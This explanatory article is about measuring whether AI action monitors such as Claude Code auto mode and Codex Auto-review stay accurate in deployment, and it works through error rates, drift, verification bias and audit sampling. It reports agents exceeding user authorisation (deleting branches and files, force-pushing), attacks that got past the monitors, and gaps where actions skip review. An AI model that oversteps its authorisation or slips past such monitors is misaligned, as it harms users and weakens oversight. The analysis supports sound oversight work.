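# Measuring whether AI action monitors stay calibrated in deployment

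## What an action monitor does and what "calibrated" means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send data or call other services on a user's behalf. An action monitor is a model that reads an action the agent proposes, or has just completed, and approves, blocks or flags it. Developers introduced these monitors largely because the older safeguard, asking a person to confirm each step, was no longer working well. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. Two action monitors in everyday use are auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

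A developer measures a monitor's error rates before release, on actions that people have already labeled with the correct answers. Conditions then change as users bring new kinds of tasks, the developer replaces the model behind the agent, or somebody rewrites the monitor's instructions. Live actions don't come with labels, so nobody can directly check whether the old error rates still hold. The operator has to work this out from the log of the monitor's decisions.

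### From proposed command to log entry

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the remote server, builds a pattern that matches some of them, and issues a command to delete those. The deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Fixed rules screen the command before any monitor reads it. Claude Code lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project through without review. Codex confines its agent to a sandbox, a set of limits on the files and network addresses it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the monitor reviews only requests that cross those limits. A monitor's log therefore covers the riskier actions, and the rates defined below count only reviewed actions. The deletion is a shell command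 with effects beyond the project folder, so it goes to the monitor.

The monitor gets only part of the transcript. In Anthropic's design, this is the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's prose or the tool outputs. Anthropic excludes the prose because it could contain a persuasive excuse for the action, and the tool outputs because they are the main route for an attacker's planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the transcript doesn't show whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. OpenAI includes relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. Two monitors can therefore judge the same action on different evidence, so an auditor assessing whether a monitor's decision was reasonable needs the evidence that monitor had.

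Anthropic's classifier first gives a one-word answer, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If that answer is "block", it rereads the same input and reasons at length before making a final decision. Ordinary software then parses the model's text and either lets the command run or sends the agent a refusal with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and escalates to the user. Because agents may retry after a block, the same bad idea can produce several log entries.

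Sometimes the software finds no verdict because the model timed out or produced unreadable output. Most designers make the system "fail closed", which means it treats a missing verdict as a refusal. An early version of the Codex reviewer, described in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, blocked the action after a timeout, malformed output or any other review error.

Finally the software writes a log entry. For a later audit, the entry needs at least these fields:

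| Field | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Input as seen | Reviewers must judge the action on the text the monitor received, after any stripping or truncation |
| Raw output | It exposes answers that the software misread |
| Parsed decision | Approve, block, flag or no verdict, with the cause of any missing verdict |
| Score | Where the monitor gives a number, the number and the threshold in force |
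| Monitor version | A new model may have new error rates |
| Prompt version | So may an old model with new instructions |
| Policy version | The written policy settles what counted as dangerous on that day |
| Session | Actions from one session resemble each other and are not independent evidence |

A timestamp and the version of the agent's own model belong there too. The policy field matters because both Anthropic and OpenAI let customers rewrite parts of the policy, so a command that the monitor should block at one company may be acceptable at another.

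Actual logs tend to hold less. According to Anthropic's telemetry documentation, Claude Code logs an event for each permission decision. The event includes identifiers for the session, the request and the tool call, along with the outcome, the source of the decision, the permission mode and a classifier verdict. The verdict is "allow", "block", "no_verdict" if the check ran without producing a usable answer, or "unavailable" if the request to the classifier failed. The event has no separate attribute for the classifier's raw output or prompt version, and it includes the command text only if an administrator turns that on. Anthropic's Cowork product also logs only metadata by default in current versions of the desktop app. This default is sensible for privacy, but it prevents relabelling, in which someone who has not seen the monitor's decision judges the logged action afresh, because that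 person would need to read the command.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Every reviewed action is either dangerous or harmless under the written policy, and the monitor either blocks or approves it, which gives four possible outcomes. An action that the monitor only flags counts as approved if it goes ahead and blocked otherwise. In a hypothetical week, the monitor reviews 100,000 actions, of which 500 are dangerous, a base rate of 0.5%. It approves 17% of the dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. Those two rates come from Anthropic's first published measurements of auto mode, while the base rate is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

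| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 415 | 398 | 813 |
| Approved | 85 | 99,102 | 99,187 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor approves, 85 out of 500, or 17%. The false block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, 398 out of 99,500, or 0.4%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI monitors, defines the same two quantities but calls the second the false alarm rate. Across the 22 models tested, the two rates tended to trade off against each other, so neither means much alone.

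The error rate among approvals is the share of approved actions that were dangerous, which is 85 out of 99,187, or 0.086%. An operator could truthfully report that more than 99.9% of approvals were correct in a week when one dangerous action in six got through. The figure also depends heavily on the base rate. Yang and colleagues paired each of their 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign one, so half of their test set is misbehaviour. With that balance, the monitor in the running example would have an error rate among approvals of 14.6%, even though its miss rate and false block rate would be the same.

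Similarly, almost half of the blocked actions (398 of 813) were harmless, even though the false block rate is very low. This is because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

### Two senses of "calibrated"

In statistics, "calibrated" usually describes scores. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that if a medical risk model is calibrated, 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have or develop the condition. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher scores to people who have the condition than to those who do not. A model can rank everyone well and still give scores that are all too high. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models that predict cardiovascular disease in British patients and discriminate about equally well. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model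 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other, which overestimates risk, would select 206.

Some monitors produce a numerical score. The early Codex reviewer, for example, gave each action a risk score and approved only those below 80. Such a threshold can work even if the score isn't a probability, but reading 80 as "an 80% chance of being dangerous" requires checking the scores against relabelled actions. That check takes a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, and the running example has only 500 dangerous actions a week, unmarked among 100,000.

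A monitor that answers only yes or no doesn't give a risk estimate that can be compared with how often actions turn out to be dangerous. It can be "calibrated" only in the other sense, meaning that its miss rate and false block rate in deployment still match those measured at validation, within the uncertainty of both measurements. A monitor that missed 17% of dangerous actions at validation and still misses 17% today is calibrated in this sense if its false block rate is also unchanged, even if 17% is too high.

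A monitor's yes-or-no decisions can stay calibrated when its scores do not. Suppose the number of dangerous actions halves, to 250 a week, but they are of the same kinds as before. The miss rate and the false block rate don't change, so the decisions are still calibrated. But the scores now overstate the risk. By Bayes' theorem, an action with a stated risk of 10% is now dangerous only about 5% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same effect in hospitals, where a model built in a setting with high disease incidence may overestimate risk where the disease is rarer.

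### Why the approval rate does not settle the matter

The share of actions that the monitor approves is the easiest figure to chart from the log, because it requires no relabelling. OpenAI tracks it in production as a measure of user friction. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report an approval rate of 99.1% under usability and measure safety separately, on synthetic dangerous cases. Some algebra shows why they were right to measure the two separately.

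Write b for the base rate, f for the false block rate and m for the miss rate. Approved actions come from two sources. Harmless actions make up a share 1 − b of the traffic, and the monitor approves a fraction 1 − f of them. Dangerous actions make up a share b, and it approves a fraction m. Hence

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b m

In the running example this is 0.995 × 0.996 + 0.005 × 0.17 = 0.99187, or 99.19%. The formula multiplies the miss rate by b, which is 0.005, so even a large change in the miss rate barely changes the result.

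| Situation | b | f | m | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As validated | 0.5% | 0.4% | 17% | 99.19% |
| Miss rate doubles | 0.5% | 0.4% | 34% | 99.27% |
| Dangerous actions become rarer | 0.397% | 0.4% | 17% | 99.27% |
| Fewer harmless actions blocked | 0.5% | 0.315% | 17% | 99.27% |
| Monitor catches nothing dangerous | 0.5% | 0.4% | 100% | 99.60% |

A monitor that has become completely useless against danger still shows an approval rate within half a percentage point of its healthy value.

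A chart of the approval rate can't show what changed, even when the change is large enough to notice. Doubling the miss rate removes 85 of the 813 weekly blocks. With 100,000 actions, that fall would stand out if actions were independent, because chance alone would move the count by about 28 in a typical week. Real actions come in sessions and are not independent, so the true week-to-week scatter is probably wider. The second, third and fourth rows of the table have the same approval rate, but they represent a dangerous deterioration, a quieter week and a welcome improvement. The approval rate is one number that depends on three unknowns, so telling those weeks apart requires labels for at least a sample of the log.

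### Three failures that resemble each other

Drift is a change over time in the monitor's error rates or in what its scores mean. It can happen because the monitor, the agent or the traffic changes. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic has given its classifier more context and new rules since publishing the 17% figure, so that figure belongs to an earlier version. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) shows the effect of changing the agent. It tested statistical detectors that learn what a healthy run looks like and raise an alarm when a run departs from it. Detectors calibrated on agents built on Qwen 2.5 scored 0.527 when applied to agents built on Llama 3.1, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Recalibrating them on Llama raised the score to 0.885. These detectors are simpler than a language model reading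 a transcript, so the drop may be a different size for that kind of monitor. A change in traffic can also raise the miss rate. If half of all dangerous actions are of an easy kind that the monitor misses 4% of the time, and half are of a hard kind that it misses 30% of the time, the overall miss rate is 17%. If the hard kind grows to four fifths of dangerous actions and the monitor stays the same, the miss rate rises to almost 25%.

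Bias toward approval is a systematic tendency to approve actions when the evidence supports blocking them. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. If the bias is present from the first day, the validation figures already include it, and no comparison over time will reveal it. The bias can also be mistaken for drift. Suppose a monitor too readily treats one approval as covering later actions in the session. As sessions grow longer, more actions follow an earlier approval, so the miss rate rises even though the bias has not changed. Drift can likewise be mistaken for a new bias, since a shift in traffic toward requests with ambiguous consent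 will make a monitor look more lenient than before.

Parsing failures occur when the surrounding software cannot read the monitor's output as a decision. Their effect on the log depends on how the software handles them. Suppose 1% of reviews in the running example fail at random. If the system fails closed and logs each failure as a block, the approval rate drops from 99.19% to 98.20%, and the monitor appears to have become more cautious. Its measured miss rate improves slightly, to 16.8%. Separate codes for missing verdicts help, but Anthropic warns that a check that fails partway through can also end as "block", so a partial outage may look like a rise in blocks. If the system fails open instead, the approval rate barely changes, at 99.20%, while the miss rate rises to 17.8%. If the log omits the raw outputs, those additional misses can't be distinguished from bias toward approval.

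## What developers have measured on monitors in use

To check a monitor against its validation figures, you need to know how good those figures are. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for auto mode and Auto-review, and OpenAI has also described a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. Few of these numbers come from anything like a random sample of live traffic, and several have no stated sample size.

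### Auto mode in March 2026

Anthropic published its first results on 25 March 2026, when the classifier ran on its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model. File reads, edits inside the project and commands that the user has allowed in advance through a permission rule all skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows every shell command, because they would exempt the riskiest commands from review. The classifier reviews the remaining shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, subagent launches and file operations outside the project.

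Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. "Overeager" here means that the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. Exfiltration means sending data somewhere it should not go.

| Test set | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% falsely blocked | 0.4% falsely blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
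| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage reduces false blocks. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would stop about 850, and the second would release about 810 of those. It also releases some dangerous actions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and the two stages together missed 17%, which suggests that the first stage had stopped about three fifths of the ones that got through. At these rates, 52 of the 85 misses in the running example's week would be among the roughly 8,100 approvals where the two stages disagreed, and 33 would be among the other 91,000. An auditor with a log of both stages' answers could therefore check the disagreements first.

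The 17% matches 9 misses in 52. With so few cases, chance alone could have moved the result a long way. The Wilson interval is a standard way of putting a range around a proportion from a small sample. For an observed proportion p in n cases it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. For the running example, that means somewhere between 47 and 149 missed dangerous actions a week.

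The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 52, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs of the classifier, whose answers can vary, but it doesn't explain the figure in its post. If the 17% is also an average, "9 in 52" is a reconstruction and the interval is approximate.

The interval also accounts only for chance, and the 52 actions were not a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same actions, the real miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and to compare designs for what text the classifier should read, which probably makes the measured miss rate a little too low. Still,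 the 17% is a better guide to ordinary use than the 5.7% on invented exfiltration attempts, because agents really attempted these 52 actions.

The false block rate looks much more precise. About 40 blocks in 10,000 calls gives an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, or somewhat wider if many calls came from the same sessions. The labels are the weak point, because the post doesn't describe how anyone decided which of the 10,000 calls were harmless. In the running example, about half of the blocks are correct, so counting every block on live traffic as a false block would roughly double the rate.

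### The August 2026 results

By August, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier and was about to make auto mode the default on several plans. It published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and an analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026. The real sessions came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged each one for review. A model graded every session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that scored 7 or above and that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

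Those percentages cover only flagged sessions, and how sessions are flagged can distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 24 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the auto mode sessions and 381 of the manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if the pipeline flags sessions for attempted actions as well as completed ones, because a session in which the monitor blocks something alarming would be flagged and then graded harmless. The bias could also run the other way, and it is impossible to tell without knowing the number of sessions in each mode and the share that the pipeline flagged.

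The users were also not a random sample. People working on confidential code may be less willing to share their data. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates auto mode's general release to 10 July, so it was still a research preview during those two months. The people using it had chosen it and may have given it different work. Even a random sample of sessions would have measured harm per session rather than the monitor's miss rate. Harm per session falls if the agent attempts fewer dangerous things, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

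Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, comes closer to measuring the monitor itself. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the monitor. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including with attacks that Anthropic had no access to. On these unseen attacks, the new monitor caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

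The attacks Anthropic hadn't seen are better evidence, because it could have fitted its changes to the others. The test also compares the monitor before and after the changes on the same actions, which revealed a small loss that a single overall rate would have hidden. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, and it warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

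Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is very weak evidence about the classifier, because an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with no monitor, so less than one success in 720 attempts would be expected anyway. For Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% succeeded in Auto-review mode, but that mode also adds a sandbox, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the monitor.

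Gusto, a payroll software company, found a classifier denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false blocks could account for all of these denials. At a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false block.

### Auto-review's published metrics

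OpenAI's best-known figure for Auto-review, a 99.1% approval rate, comes from internal Codex sessions in March 2026. Trębacz and colleagues calculated it on requests that users had already approved by hand, so it measures agreement with those users. If all of those approvals were right, Auto-review's false block rate on requests to leave the sandbox was 0.9%. But some of the blocked requests may have been dangerous ones that users approved out of habit and Auto-review correctly blocked. The metric also leaves out requests that users refused, which would have been a natural place to look for dangerous requests that Auto-review would approve.

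The same post gives an approval rate of 99.93% across all actions. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review, and Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720. So the 99.93% figure mostly counts actions that the monitor never reviewed.

OpenAI measured safety on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. This is hard to compare with auto mode's 17% because the test cases differed. OpenAI's covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations, while Anthropic's were actions its employees had happened to notice. OpenAI's post also gives no case counts, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 9.7%.

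The prompt injection results show how much a miss rate can depend on the labels. Auto-review caught 99.3% of attacks that tried to run code remotely, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They explain that the monitor mostly allowed these extra cases because the harm wasn't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If the researchers were right, many of the supposed misses were correct approvals of actions mislabelled as dangerous.

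In production, OpenAI tracks how often agents ask to leave the sandbox, how often Auto-review approves or rejects those requests, how much delay it adds, which commands frequently come up for review, and how often users override it. Overrides are useful evidence about false blocks, because a user who overrides a block presumably thinks it was wrong. None of these measures provides similar evidence about misses. When the monitor approves a dangerous action, nobody is prompted, so the user has nothing to override. OpenAI looks for misses through red-teaming, in which people and AI models try to make the system fail. Red-teaming found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, but it can only show that a kind of miss exists, not how often it happens in ordinary use.

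### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI also monitors its employees' use of coding agents and sends alerts to human reviewers. According to IT Brief UK, in its first five months the system covered tens of millions of coding trajectories, or records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model deliberately pursues a hidden goal.

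The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected a top-level event. When something happens zero times in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so for 20 million trajectories the rate of top-level alerts is below about 0.15 per million. The limit on the rate of actual events is this figure divided by the share of them that the monitor detects. It is 0.3 per million if the monitor detects half of them and 15 per million if it detects one in a hundred. With no real case on record, OpenAI can estimate that share only from artificial cases.

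OpenAI has one check on misses that uses real events. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. If the monitor caught all of 10 reported interactions, its miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With 100 reports, the limit would be about 3%. These limits apply only to misbehaviour that employees notice and report, and the misbehaviour that a monitor most needs to catch may be harder to spot.

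### Actions that never reach the monitor

All of the monitor error rates above leave out actions that the monitor never reviewed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 128 requests with deliberately ambiguous limits on what the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 took a route that auto mode exempts from review, and 51 of the 93 went beyond the user's authorisation. The classifier never ran on any of the 93, so an auditor who correctly relabelled every classifier decision would still miss those 51. The test concentrated on borderline cases, and Ji and colleagues caution that its error rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, but the classifier's log omits exempt actions whatever the error rate.

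Some sessions never appear in a monitor's log because the monitor is switched off. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review switched on. Deletions in those sessions would not have affected Auto-review's measured miss rate.

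Monitoring may also cover only a sample of activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that the cyber incidents behind a worsened misalignment rating all occurred on a surface where monitoring sampled 0.2% of activity. At that rate, random sampling has a one in 500 chance of picking up any particular incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This is an improvement, but it means a rise in recorded incidents could come from wider coverage rather than worse behaviour.

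### Why the figures form no time series

Auto mode's miss rate was 17% in March, then 12% and 7% in August. The monitor may well have steadily improved, but these figures don't establish that. Only the two August figures come from the same kind of test, and almost everything else changed between the spring and the end of the year.

| | First results, March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 by default |
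| Added context | None of the later additions | Repository visibility and state |
| Policy | More than twenty block rules | Many rules added, some relaxed |
| Test of misses | 52 real overeager actions | Synthetic attacks |
| Users | Employees and preview customers | Default for most interactive sessions |

The classifier can differ from one session to another. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Sonnet 5 as the default. Anthropic can substitute another model from its own servers, and some sessions use a different one because of the agent's model or an organisation's settings. The model stays fixed within a session once the first check has settled it, but two sessions on the same afternoon may have different monitors with different error rates.

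Changes to the rules are harder to handle because they change what counts as a mistake. Until version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, auto mode by default blocked any push of code directly to a repository's main branch. Later versions generally allow such pushes if their content breaks no other rule. Suppose 4 of the 9 misses in March had been pushes that the later versions allow. Under the later policy they would be correct approvals, leaving 5 misses among 48 dangerous actions. The miss rate would drop from 17% to about 10% without any change in the classifier's decisions.

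The traffic also changed. Auto mode began in March as a preview for Team plan customers, became generally available in July, and became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August. By early December, Anthropic had made it the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. People who get auto mode by default probably give their agents different tasks and supervise them differently from people who turned it on themselves, so the mix of dangerous actions would have shifted even if the classifier and policy had stayed the same.

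OpenAI's April figures also predate a change to Auto-review. Its default settings for cyber-capable models changed on 5 August, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026). As of early December 2026, the April figures appear to be the latest that OpenAI has published for Auto-review, and the August results appear to be the latest published error rates for auto mode.

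Repeating the March test with the same policy would have solved only part of the problem, because 52 overeager actions are too few to reliably detect even a halving of the miss rate. If a new set of 52 had produced 4 misses instead of 9, the miss rate would have been 7.7%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 18%. That overlaps with much of the original interval of 9% to 30%, so the drop could easily be chance.

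## Drawing a sample from the log

The log of a monitor in daily use holds far more than 52 actions, so an operator can build a much larger test set than Anthropic's. But relabelling is slow, because a reviewer has to read the transcript and work out what the user agreed to. Suppose the operator in the running example has time to relabel about 2,000 of the 100,000 actions reviewed in a week. Whether the operator learns anything about the miss rate depends on which actions it relabels.

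### Why reviewing the blocks is not enough

Many operators start with blocks and alerts, because someone has to handle them anyway. Relabelling all 813 blocks in the running example would show that 415 of them, or 51%, were right. It would not help estimate the miss rate, because every miss is among the approvals. If the monitor had missed 4,150 dangerous actions instead of 85, the log would still contain 813 blocks and 99,187 approvals.

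*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) presents a method that ranks an agent monitor's alarms so that reviewers see the likely false ones first. With 5% of the queue checked, it found a third more false alarms than an existing method did. That saves reviewers time, but the queue contains only actions that the monitor flagged, so reviewing it can't reveal what the monitor missed.

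Adding user complaints can mislead the auditor further. If users report 5 of the 85 misses, the auditor has 415 caught actions and 5 missed ones, which looks like a miss rate of 1.2%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among people with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

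The statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that assumes people without biopsies resemble biopsied people with the same scan result. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, so an estimated 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans had it. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, so an estimated 50 of all 400 people with normal scans had it. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

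For an action monitor, suppose the auditor relabels a of the A approvals and finds x dangerous, and relabels b of the B blocks and finds y dangerous. Then

estimated miss rate = (A·x/a) / (A·x/a + B·y/b)

The correction is valid only if, among actions with the same decision, the chance of relabelling doesn't depend on whether the action was dangerous. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Random selection guarantees it, but choosing actions based on user complaints badly violates it. If users complain about 50 approvals and 20 turn out to be dangerous, the formula applies that 40% rate to all approvals and gives a miss rate of 99%.

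Complaints can still set a minimum for the miss rate, even if the people who complain are unrepresentative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows this for moderation systems, where confirmed user reports give a minimum for the number of violations missed. If reviewers confirm 20 reported misses in the running example, the miss rate is at least 20 out of 435, or 4.6%. A week without complaints doesn't set a maximum, since users may not have noticed the damage.

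Some auditors might instead relabel the blocks carefully and count an approval as correct if nobody reported an incident afterwards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung clots that took a similar shortcut. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive test, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Using a weaker check for negative results makes a test look better than it is. The check would be weaker still for an action monitor, because leaked data may never be noticed.

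### A simple random sample of approvals

The auditor therefore has to relabel approvals, and the simplest way to choose them is at random. For much the same reason, social media platforms sample posts they have left up, and health insurers sample claims they have paid. Random sampling finds few misses, however, because they are so rare. In 1,000 random approvals from the running example, the auditor should expect to find 0.86 misses, and 42% of such samples would contain none.

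Suppose the auditor relabels 2,000 approved actions and 200 blocked ones, and finds that 102 of the blocked actions were dangerous. Each miss in the sample, meaning a dangerous action that the monitor approved, then adds about 50 to the estimated total.

| Misses found in 2,000 approvals | Chance of this result | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 11% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% |
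| 3 | 15% | 26% |
| 4 | 6% | 32% |

Every row describes the same monitor, which has a true miss rate of 17%. Cronin and Vickers found this instability in published research too. A 2004 study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer reported that, after correction for verification bias, the test caught 100% of cases. The researchers had found no missed cases, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding one would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

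When a sample contains no misses, the rule of three, which is the 3/n limit applied earlier to OpenAI's alerts, gives an upper limit on the share of approvals that are dangerous. If that share is p, the chance of finding no misses in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* attributes the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. If an auditor finds no misses in 1,000 approvals, the limit is 0.3% of approvals, or 298 misses in the week. With 415 dangerous actions caught, the miss rate could be as high as 42%.

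By the same arithmetic, the auditor needs roughly 3,500 approvals (3 divided by 0.000857) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Auditors call this discovery sampling. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, applies it to surfaces divided into a grid and calculates the chance that a random sample includes at least one unacceptable cell. Discovery sampling suits cases like those described in *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, where auditors expect the inventory to comply and a single defect often triggers action.

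Discovery sampling is better suited to errors that should never happen, such as an approval that breaks a rule with no exceptions, than to a monitor with a known miss rate of 17%, which is expected to miss some cases. A sample of 3,500 would include at least one miss 95% of the time if the monitor were working as validated, and 99.7% of the time if its miss rate had doubled.

Lawyers have a close equivalent to sampling approvals, called an elusion test. When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, they draw a random sample from the discard pile and count the relevant documents in it. ACEDS's *there is no one size fits all sample size*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains that this test is becoming popular partly because estimating the share of relevant documents caught takes many labels when few documents are relevant. In a US case on FindLaw, a company called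 Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of about 590,000 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. That suggests there were about 490 in the whole pile, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,780. The rate of 0.083% is almost the same as the error rate among approvals in the running example.

*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in AI compilers, shows the same problem in a filter for bug reports. It estimated that its initial filtering missed about 45 relevant reports, with an interval from 14 to 111, so its miss rate was between 5% and 30%.

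The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true number of misses. To get it down to 17 misses, a fifth of the true number, the operator would have to relabel about 22,500 randomly chosen approvals, nearly a quarter of the week's total.

### Putting more labels where misses are likely

An auditor can do better with stratified sampling, which divides the log into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose the auditor uses a risk score from simple rules or a small model to split the approvals into two strata. The 2,000 approvals with the highest scores contain 60 of the 85 misses, and the other 97,187 contain 25.

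If the auditor samples the high-risk stratum more heavily, the raw counts will be misleading. The remedy is to weight each relabelled action by one divided by its probability of selection. These are called inverse-probability weights, and the resulting total is the Horvitz-Thompson estimate:

estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the dangerous approvals found

where πᵢ is the probability that action i entered the sample. Suppose the auditor draws 359 high-risk approvals and 1,641 low-risk ones, and finds 11 misses in the first group and 1 in the second. Each high-risk miss represents 5.6 approvals and each low-risk miss represents 59, so the estimate is about 120 misses. Without the weights, 12 misses in 2,000 labels would suggest 595.

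The auditor also has to decide how many labels each stratum gets. For a stratum with N approvals, of which a share p are dangerous, n labels contribute about N²p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the estimated total. The variance is the square of the standard error. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the total variance as small as possible by giving each stratum labels in proportion to

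N × √(p(1 − p))

This comes to 341 for the high-risk stratum and 1,558 for the low-risk one, so with 2,000 labels the split is 359 to 1,641.

| Design | High-risk labels | Low-risk labels | Standard error of estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 40 | about 1,960 | 65 |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Neyman | 359 | 1,641 | 42 |

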